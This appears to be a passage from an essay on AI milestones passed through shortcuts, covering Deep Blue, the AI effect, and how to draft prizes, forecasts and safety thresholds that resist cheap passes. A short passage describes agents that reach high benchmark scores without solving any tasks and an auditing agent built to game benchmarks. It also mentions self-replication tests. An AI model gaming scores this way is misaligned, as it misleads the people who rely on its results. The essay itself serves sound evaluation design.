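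A shortcut can succeed even with an independent adjudicator. The Boston judges and the ARC scoring system applied their rules correctly, but those rules allowed the shortcuts. Independence matters more when the wording is loose, because the adjudicator then has to supply the missing conditions, as the Fudan researchers did for self-replication.

### The AI effect

People who build a system that passes a famous test often hear that it was "only engineering". They usually reply that critics dismiss every achievement once they understand it, a habit called the AI effect. O'Toole (2024), in *Quote*, traces sayings about the effect to 1971, when researchers were already describing AI as a collective name for problems nobody yet knew how to solve by computer. Software for algebra and calculus, for example, began as an AI project and now counts as ordinary algorithm design. Several books credit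 John McCarthy, a founder of the field, with the line "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore", but O'Toole found no attribution to him before October 2011, after his death.

Some critics do change their definition after every AI success, but that doesn't show that any particular criticism is wrong. Other critics learn that a test was worse than they had thought, and both groups say much the same thing afterward. To tell them apart, we need to know what they expected beforehand.

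In September 2026, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, posted that AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agrees with Marcus about Huang but accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he had helped develop a published definition of AGI and then switched to ten requirements from a bet, several of them closer to superintelligence. Readers can check that accusation against the published definition, but they have no way to check Huang's claim.

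### Deep Blue

Chess is a better test of the AI effect, because prominent researchers had said in advance what they thought it required. According to the Computer History Museum, Western culture saw chess as the height of intellectual activity, and the founders of AI agreed. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of those founders, predicted that a computer would be world champion within a decade. He expected it to win by choosing promising moves, as people do. Douglas Hofstadter went further in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, in a passage quoted in Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter thought that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might well answer, "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry."

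Search turned out to be enough. A player has about 38 legal moves at each turn, so following every line for twelve turns, six by each side, leads to about 9 × 10<sup>18</sup> positions. At Deep Blue's average speed of 126 million positions per second, that would take roughly 2,300 years. But alpha-beta pruning lets a program stop examining a move as soon as it finds one reply that refutes it, which can reduce the effective number of choices per turn to about six. Twelve turns then lead to about 2.2 billion positions, which Deep Blue could search in about 17 seconds.

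Campbell, Hoane and Hsu's *Deep Blue* (2001) describes the chess machine they built at IBM, which had 480 special-purpose chips. In a three-minute search, it looked about twelve turns ahead on every line and further on lines with forced replies. After losing to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996, the team decided that the search was good enough and spent most of its time on how the machine judged positions. The new chips recognized about 8,000 features of a position, some of which the team had added after seeing mistakes in the 1996 games. The Computer History Museum's explanation, that the machine won mainly by being faster than earlier programs that used much the same software, is therefore a little too simple.

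In May 1997 Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5, which met the condition for the $100,000 Fredkin Prize. The prize dated from 1980 and was for the first computer to defeat the world champion under standard tournament conditions, according to EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess*. Deep Blue's three builders split the money, as the Los Angeles Times' *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize* reports. If the target was championship chess, Deep Blue fully met it, but people who had expected general intelligence to come with it could say the milestone was met only in letter.

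Hofstadter had already changed his mind in February 1996, after Deep Blue won one game in a match it lost. "I used to think chess required thought", he said in The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, and he now realized that it didn't. He compared playing chess without deep thinking to flying without flapping wings. His change of mind was a reasonable response to the evidence, although it sounds like the AI effect. He had predicted that unbeatable chess would come only with general intelligence, and a program without general intelligence was close to disproving that.

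McCarthy's complaint was about research. Another scientist had called chess the fruit fly of AI, meaning a simple subject that could teach general lessons. *AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997) compares computer chess to what genetics would have been if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies for racing. Early programs tried to pick out promising moves and reuse what they learned in similar positions, but developers dropped these ideas because raw computing power won more games. McCarthy wanted tournaments with severe limits on computation.

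The best reply came from the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997) in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* He agreed that the machine was unintelligent, but only because it was so narrow that it could not even talk about the game it had just won. He rejected the argument that it merely searched "blindly", since any explanation of intelligence must eventually break it into steps that are not themselves intelligent. A grandmaster may be unconsciously comparing the board with 10,000 remembered positions, which would look just as mechanical if a computer did it. McDermott also used the wing analogy to make the opposite point, that an airplane really flies even though it does not flap its wings.

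McDermott seems right. "That was only engineering" is a fair complaint if the critic can name something that the target capability includes and the system can't do, but not if the critic is merely describing how the system works. The philosopher John Searle, whom The Spokesman-Review's article also quotes, held that human intelligence requires consciousness. Whether it does is a separate question that no chess result could settle.

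### Three checks

Three checks help separate fair complaints from unfair ones: whether a simple baseline also passes, whether the system can handle close variants of the task, and how soon general systems gained the wider ability. The table applies the first two.

| Case | Does a simple baseline pass? | Does the system handle close variants? |
|---|---|---|
| Weintraub's program, 1991 | yes, it used ELIZA's methods | no, the judges had to stay on topic |
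| Deep Blue, 1997 | no | no |
| Go-Explore, 2018 | partly, since its search pressed random buttons | partly, after retraining |
| AlphaGeometry, 2024 | yes, random points solved as many problems | partly, many problems don't fit its language |
| o3 on ARC-AGI-1, 2024 | no, though search programs did fairly well | no, the released o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 |
| Fudan self-replication, 2024 | yes, a short script can copy files | untested against defenses |
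| GPT-4.5 as a human, 2025 | no | mostly, judging by similar models |
| Olympiad models, 2025 | none known | mostly, newer models solved every problem in 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, 2026 | no, brute force needs too many actions | probably |

Deep Blue shows why one check is not enough. No simple program could have beaten Kasparov, and even IBM's 1996 machine, with 216 chips, lost to him 4 to 2. But Davis points out that Deep Blue couldn't answer elementary questions such as whether a bishop on a black square can ever reach a white one. McCarthy proposed a test closer to ordinary chess, played on a board 8 squares by 32. He expected people to play it almost as well as ordinary chess, by dividing the board into regions, while programs would face too many moves to search deeply. Nobody seems to have tried this on Deep Blue, so his prediction remains a plausible guess.

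The baseline check can also come too late. Researchers took almost two years to show that random guessing could match AlphaGeometry. A variant of a test is informative only if people find it about as easy as the original. Otherwise, a low score may just mean that the variant is harder.

The variant check is the most useful for GPT-6 Astra. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers and benchmark creators attribute the model's record scores to heavy prompt optimization. ARC Prize's results give this explanation little support, at least on ARC-AGI-3. The adapter behind the 99.9% score only improves the model's memory, and the model scored 96.7% with it even at the lowest reasoning setting.

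Success at a very different game is better evidence. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, reports that Astra won NetHack, a long and unforgiving dungeon game, on its third attempt. In January, Kenny had believed that a language model could win only with a carefully handmade harness, but Astra wrote its own, and Kenny contributed no code. Astra had reference material, including the game's source code, so this was not a test of learning an unknown game.

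Epoch AI had three earlier models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, play the card game Earthborne Rangers up to 30 times each, and encouraged them to take notes and learn from mistakes. Their scores stayed far below an expert's and did not improve. If Astra and its successors improve with practice at this game, the case that they can learn games in general will be much stronger.

### How soon general systems caught up

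The remaining check is to measure the time between a well-known shortcut and the first general system with roughly the ability people had wanted.

| Task | Shortcut | General system | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlike conversation | Weintraub's program, November 1991 | GPT-4.5 with a persona, 2025 | about 33 years |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Go-Explore, November 2018 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | almost 8 years |
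| Olympiad mathematics | AlphaGeometry, January 2024 | OpenAI's and Google's models, July 2025 | 18 months |

The end dates are debatable, especially for Montezuma's Revenge, because the game was paused while Astra computed its moves. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), GPT-4o identified that it needed to fetch the key but scored zero, against 4,753 for a human. *AtariBench* (2026) tested newer general models, though not GPT-6, in 30-second runs. Programs trained for a single game still came first in 14 of the 16 games that allowed a comparison. Anyone who requires fast reactions as well as planning could reasonably say this interval hasn't ended.

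People who dismissed Weintraub's program were right for three decades, while those who dismissed AlphaGeometry because it could only do geometry were right for a year and a half. Taken at face value, the intervals suggest that a shortcut used to be almost no guide to when the real ability would arrive, and that the real ability now follows soon after. Passing a milestone by a shortcut would then be a better sign than before that the real ability is coming, but it would leave much less time to prepare.

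However, the three cases can't establish a trend. If the intervals had nothing to do with the dates of the shortcuts, they would still come out in descending order one time in six. A more serious problem is that all three intervals ended between early 2025 and September 2026, probably because general language models became much better. If intervals end at about the same time, those that started later are shorter. A shortcut from 2010 would have had an interval of about 15 years, and one from 2023 an interval of two or three, even if shortcuts were no more informative in 2023 than in 2010.

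The intervals also depend on the chosen starting point. For the ARC puzzles, Astra's success in September 2026 came about six years after the 2020 contest but less than two years after o3. The table leaves out shortcuts whose target capability hasn't arrived, such as the one in the Fudan team's self-replication test.

Still, the common cause gives some reason to expect a short interval now between meeting a milestone in letter and having the real ability, at least for tasks that people do on a computer. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.50% when the test came out, according to R&D World, and it rose to 99.9% in less than six months. Anyone who sees a milestone met only in letter today and assumes that the real ability is decades away would need a specific reason.

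### What a wrong verdict costs

How much a wrong verdict matters depends on what people do with it. Giving a prize to the wrong program wastes money and attention. The Loebner committee lost $1,500 in 1991 and could hold another contest the next year. Rejecting a capable program harms the organizers even less, since the entrant can come back.

In forecasting, the harm is misinformation. The website behind *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) lists as missed the prediction that AI would write 90% of code, while Amodei counts it as true inside Anthropic. A company that plans its hiring around either verdict may be wrong about its own software team. Anyone who treats the open "weakly general AI" question as proof that such systems don't exist is also misinformed, and will underestimate what they can already buy.

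Safety rules differ because other people bear much of the harm from a miss. A false alarm can lead to paperwork, delay or expensive security for a harmless model. But if a dangerous model stays below a threshold, nobody has to add safeguards, and outsiders may not learn that there was anything to check. A miss is worst when the threshold is the only protection. Under a reporting law like California's, a miss mostly deprives the public of information. If a company uses a threshold to decide whether to protect a model from theft, a miss could let criminals steal the model, and correcting the threshold later wouldn't undo the theft.

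## How to write a threshold that expects a cheap pass

Somebody who set out to win the 1991 Loebner Prize with as little work as possible could probably have found the "whimsical conversation" loophole in an afternoon. People who write a milestone can look for such loopholes before they publish it, when nobody has yet trained for the test or bet on the result. But every precaution they add has a drawback, often a higher chance of a miss.

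### Before anyone competes

The easiest precaution is to state the target capability next to the criteria. Readers can then see the gap between the two, and an adjudicator can refer to the statement when the criteria don't settle a case. The statement needs a defined role, because contestants are less sure what wins if it can overrule the criteria. On Metaculus, for example, a question's background text normally only gives context, and the resolution criteria decide the outcome.

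The headline matters too, because many people read nothing else. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* asks whether the headline makes a stronger or weaker claim than the criteria. The "weakly general AI" question apparently began with a headline about the "first artificial general intelligence system", and that headline would have failed the check.

Forecasters can estimate how likely a false alarm is. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a small play-money market on the companion question with the harder criteria. It resolves "yes" if its creator finds it absurd to call the first system that meets those criteria AGI. Traders have put the chance at 76%. This is a rough measure because one person's opinion will settle the market, but it is worrying for anyone who wants to use the companion question as a threshold.

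Authors can also pay outsiders to look for the easiest way to pass. Gil's *Types of specification problems in forecasting* mentions that Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, offered bounties of hundreds of dollars for flaws in its criteria. *Best practices for question writing* describes two kinds of flaw. In a "spurious resolution", an event fits the question's wording but not its intent. For instance, if the US government nationalized Ford for its car factories, a question about nationalizing an AI lab would resolve "yes" because Ford also researches self-driving cars. In a "trivial pathway", the answer depends on something uninteresting. For example, the date of the first superhuman Angry Birds program may depend mostly on whether anyone competent bothers to write one.

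AI agents can now do part of this search. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that one team's agent scored 100% on six benchmarks, about 98% on a seventh and 73% on an eighth without solving any tasks. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) presents a similar auditing agent, BenchJack, which studies how a benchmark works, checks it against a list of known flaws, and then tries to get the highest possible score without doing the intended work. The score is a convenient target because anyone can verify it, whereas checking a claim that a benchmark is flawed takes much longer.

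Such audits are good at finding faults in scoring software, but they would probably not have revealed that random points solve Olympiad geometry problems. Bounties have limits too, since a contestant who knows a shortcut to a $700,000 prize won't sell it for $500. Bounties can also backfire. Gil notes that an early version of Augur, another prediction market, let people profit when a question turned out to be invalid, so scammers wrote invalid questions on purpose.

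Running baselines first would have taken some weeks of work, but it would have revealed the geometry shortcut. The person who runs the baselines should want them to do well. Wu's method, for example, did much better once researchers outside the AlphaGeometry team ran it.

### Conditions in the text

Hidden variants of a task prevent a system from passing with memorized answers or with methods that fit only the published examples. It takes a lot of work to write them and to check that people find them about as easy as the originals. Outsiders also can't inspect hidden tasks for mistakes, and each use risks a leak.

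The ARC Prize shows how an organizer can also limit resources. Each limit blocks a different shortcut but can also cause its own kind of miss.

| Limit on | Shortcut it blocks | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| money | buying a score with search | excludes capable systems that are still expensive, and loosens as computing gets cheaper |
| time | days of search on a problem meant for hours | excludes a system that only needs a faster computer |
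| attempts | reporting the best of many runs | a capable system may have one bad day |
| harness | help from the people who built it | a bad standard harness can hide real ability |

Allowing more attempts makes a pass more likely whether or not a system has the target capability. Suppose a system with the capability passes 90% of the time and one without it passes 2% of the time. If the rules allow three independent attempts instead of one, the capable system's chance of failing drops from 10% to 0.1%, but the other system's chance of passing rises from 2% to about 6%. A prize should probably allow only one attempt, while a safety test should probably allow several.

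Authors can also list in advance what will not count. For a research milestone, the list might include agent-workdays and other measures of activity. But people will assume anything missing from the list is allowed.

### Why four criteria may be no better than one

Adding criteria does little to make a milestone stricter if one method can meet them all. Suppose a system without the target capability has a 50% chance of meeting each of four criteria. If the chances are independent, it meets all four with probability 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or about 6%. But if one method meets all of them whenever it meets any, the chance stays at 50%. Even a 20% chance that such a method exists and works keeps the combined figure at 20% or higher.

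Extra criteria also make a capable system more likely to fail. It might fail each one 10% of the time for an irrelevant reason, such as answer format. If those failures are independent, it meets all four criteria only 66% of the time. In the earlier Bayesian example, a pass on a single criterion raised a 20% starting belief to 31%. A pass on four criteria that share one shortcut would raise it to only about 25%, because the three extra criteria exclude some capable systems but no incapable ones.

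Criteria should therefore be difficult for different reasons, so that a method that meets one will probably fail another. In the "weakly general AI" question, the Atari game is the criterion that differs, since the other three all involve answering in text and one language model can attempt them all. It has also delayed the resolution of the whole question.

Authors can avoid that by reporting each criterion separately. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend splitting a vague subject, such as the decline of the United States, into several testable questions, for example about its GDP ranking and the dollar's role as a reserve currency. Gil warns that this spreads forecasters' attention more thinly, and readers also have to combine the answers themselves.

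### Judges and adjudicators

Expert judges who try to expose a system keep it from passing with the kind of persona that worked in Boston. They cost more than volunteers, and organizing them takes time that a forecasting platform rarely has. Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve. For roughly the top 1% of questions by expected impact, it can name a "Resolution Council", a person or group with authority to decide the outcome.

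Whoever decides whether a milestone has been met should have no stake in the result. On Polymarket, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on disputed outcomes. Barron's (2026) checked a random sample of 50 such votes and found that 36 included voters who had bet on the market in question. In every case, they voted for the outcome that would pay them. This doesn't prove bad faith, since people also bet on what they believe, but outsiders can't tell the difference. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* quotes a voter who defended the practice as a choice between "traders with a conflict of interest, or morons with no conflict of interest". The voter is partly right, because many of the people who best understand an AI result work for the companies or own their shares. Whoever sets a milestone can pay independent experts to judge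 it, and the fee is usually worth paying for a verdict people trust.

### Precise rules or broad standards

Whoever writes a threshold decides how much freedom to give the adjudicator, as lawmakers do with laws. They can write a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, or a standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing, because lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while courts decide what a standard requires afterward.

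Rules usually take more work to write, because the writers must work out the answers in advance. Standards take more work to apply, because every driver and judge has to work out the answers again. Suppose a rule takes 100 days to write and one day to apply to each case, while a standard takes 10 days to write and 10 to apply. Both take 110 days if they cover ten cases. The rule takes less time overall only if it covers more than ten.

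By this reasoning, a threshold that covers every large training run should be a rule, and a milestone judged only once, such as the arrival of AGI, should be a standard. But a standard works only if both sides trust the judge. *Systematizing epistemics* gives trust and predictability as the two main reasons to prefer rules. The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft made sense as a standard by the same reasoning, but it left Microsoft dependent on OpenAI's judgment.

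Kaplow also separates the timing from how detailed a law is. People who complain that rules catch harmless cases and miss harmful ones are often comparing a crude rule with a standard that a judge applies in detail. Adding detail to the rule can close part of that gap, as when the US government added performance per unit of area to its limits on chips.

Forecasting platforms have had to settle many conflicts between letter and spirit. Metaculus compares its criteria to a legal contract and follows the written text whenever it can. If the facts are clear but the question doesn't cover them, it annuls the question and nobody gets a score. *Systematizing epistemics* includes a similar principle that the author's intent should decide between readings of an unclear text, but shouldn't change the result when the text is clear.

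Reading criteria strictly can produce results that seem absurd. Gil describes a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile. North Korea launched one, but the market resolved "no" because the criteria required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to give it. Polymarket had a similar dispute in 2026 over whether Strategy, a company that holds bitcoin, would sell any by May 31. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that the company sold 32 bitcoins in the last days of May and disclosed the sale on June 1. Polymarket then added a note that confirmation after the deadline did not qualify, and 98.6% of the voting power backed "no". One trader claimed to have lost $500,000.

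Looser reading also causes problems. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* says voters also consider the "spirit" of a market, so a bet on whether somebody ate a sandwich would probably exclude hot dogs. The guide also criticizes voters for inconsistency. They accepted credible news reports as proof of who had won a primary for mayor of New York but insisted on official confirmation for a car race, although both markets allowed news reports.

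The bitcoin dispute had a simple remedy that Polymarket already used for earthquakes. An earthquake had to happen before August, but it could appear on the official list up to a week later. AI milestones also need separate deadlines for the achievement and the evidence, because a company may finish a system months before anyone outside can test it.

A review date lets authors update an outdated rule, but it also lets interested parties move the threshold. Authors can reduce that risk by setting the date in advance and applying changes only to later systems. For forecasts, Gil suggests leaving the old question up and adding a better one, so that nobody loses points for relying on the original wording.

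### When a doubtful pass should still trigger action

Even a well-drafted threshold will sometimes give doubtful results, and somebody has to decide whether to act. Let p be the probability that a system has the target capability, given that it passed. If nobody acts, the expected loss is p × the cost of a miss. If somebody acts, it is (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. Acting is therefore worthwhile when

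p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

| Belief after the pass (p) | Act if a miss costs more than this many false alarms |
|---|---|
| 92% | 0.09 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 31% | 2.2 |
| 5% | 19 |

In the example where half of the incapable systems could pass, a pass left a 31% chance that the system was capable. Acting on that chance is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 2.2 times as bad as a false alarm. Many safety thresholds easily meet that condition, but prizes usually don't. If paying the wrong winner is ten times as bad as making the right one wait, the organizers need to be at least 91% sure before they pay. Safety rules can therefore tolerate more shortcuts than prizes can.

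Companies will often calculate differently from the public. Suppose that a miss does ten times as much total harm as a false alarm, but the company bears only a fifth of the harm from a miss and all of the harm from a false alarm. The public would want action once p exceeds 9%, while the company would wait until it exceeds 33%. At 31%, even a company that calculated honestly would wait when the public would be better off if it acted.

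Safety rules can reduce the burden of false alarms by using an easy test to trigger an investigation, then requiring full safeguards only if the investigation confirms the capability. The EU's rebuttable presumption works roughly like this, and a company could use the easier RepliBench tasks as the first test for self-replication. In the earlier example of 1,000 systems, 580 passed the easy test, but only 180 of them had the capability. If an investigation confirms 95% of the capable systems and clears 90% of the others, the full safeguards apply to 211 systems, 171 of them capable, instead of 580. The investigation misses nine more capable systems and delays the full safeguards somewhat. Temporary safeguards during the investigation limit the harm from the delay, as when OpenAI restricted Astra before it had finished its tests.

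People learn to ignore an alarm that is usually false. This objection is most serious when the danger is rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 systems are dangerous, the same tripwire flags 9 of them along with 495 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. Investigators who have cleared fifty systems in a row may skim the next report. If they recognize only 60% of the flagged dangerous systems, they will find about five. A stricter tripwire that flags 7 dangerous systems and 50 harmless ones would do better if investigators stayed alert enough to recognize 95% of the flagged dangerous systems, because they would find between six and seven.

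A tripwire can be too sensitive even when misses would do serious harm. The people who set it should base its sensitivity on how many cases the investigators can examine properly. They should also avoid calling a tripped wire a "crossed red line", because that makes an ordinary false alarm look like a failed prediction of disaster.

### A worked draft: the automated AI researcher

OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In October 2025 Altman called it "a legitimate AI researcher", according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). In September 2026 OpenAI described its aim as a system that can work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment. Neither description is a test. A first attempt at one might read:

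> By March 31, 2028, OpenAI announces an AI system that has completed, without human help, an AI research project that would take a skilled researcher a month, with a publishable result.

This has a date, a task length and a condition on human help, which makes it better than the definition of the intern, but it is still easy to game. OpenAI could start 500 projects and announce the one that worked. Across those 500 attempts, even a system that succeeds 1% of the time would have a more than 99% chance of at least one success. The month of work could be drudgery that ordinary software can do, such as training the same model with a thousand different settings. People could write a detailed plan before the project starts and truthfully say that nobody helped afterward. The result might already be in an old paper, as with the Erdős problems, and OpenAI's own staff could judge it publishable.

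The draft could also reject a system that should pass. A ban on all human help would disqualify a system whose operators approve risky actions, even though OpenAI says it wants human supervision. A system that is ready in March but announced in April would also fail.

The revision describes the target capability before listing the criteria. Given a broad goal in AI research, the system can decide what to try and reliably produce new results that other researchers can use, with about as much guidance as an experienced colleague needs. It should be able to do all six parts of research listed in OpenAI's September post: deciding, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating.

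1. OpenAI freezes the system by March 31, 2028. Five researchers with no financial stake in OpenAI or its competitors then give it 20 research goals that it has not seen. Each goal names a question but no method, and would take a skilled researcher four to eight weeks.
2. Before the test, the panel tries every goal on ordinary search software and on the best public model of 2026, and replaces any goal that either one achieves.
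3. The system gets one run per goal, with a time limit and computing budget that the panel has published in advance.
4. People may pause the system, block an unsafe action or repair a broken machine. They may not suggest ideas, correct its code or choose among its results. OpenAI gives the panel a log of every intervention.
5. Three outside specialists per goal look for earlier work and rerun the main experiment. The system passes if at least 12 of the 20 results are new, correct and useful.
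6. Agent running time, spending, lines of code, numbers of experiments and staff surveys do not count.
7. By September 30, 2028, the panel publishes two verdicts: whether the system met the criteria, and whether the panel thinks it has the target capability. Forecasts depend only on the first.
8. The panel may revise the criteria in March 2027 and not after that.

Having two verdicts lets the panel apply the purpose without changing the rules for people who forecast on the text. The pass mark of 12 works as follows, if success on one goal is independent of success on another:

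| System's true success rate | Chance of at least 3 of 20 | Chance of at least 12 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | almost 0% |
| 30% | 96% | 0.5% |
| 50% | almost 100% | 25% |
| 75% | almost 100% | 96% |

The 60 reviews alone would cost $360,000 if each took three days at $2,000 a day. OpenAI could easily afford that, but a forecasting platform probably couldn't. The test also needs OpenAI's cooperation. The panel can't set goals that depend on the company's confidential models, so a system could do excellent work inside OpenAI and still fail the test. And OpenAI could train the system on thousands of imitation goals, which would make projects of this length a poorer guide to how it would manage a research program that lasts years.

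The same test with a pass mark of 12 would be far too late as a safety trigger, because a system that succeeds at half of such projects would usually fail the test but could already speed up AI research considerably. A company could instead run the test every few months on its newest models and start an investigation when a model succeeds at at least three projects. That would catch a system with a 30% success rate 96% of the time, and a system with a 5% success rate would set off a false alarm in about one test out of thirteen.
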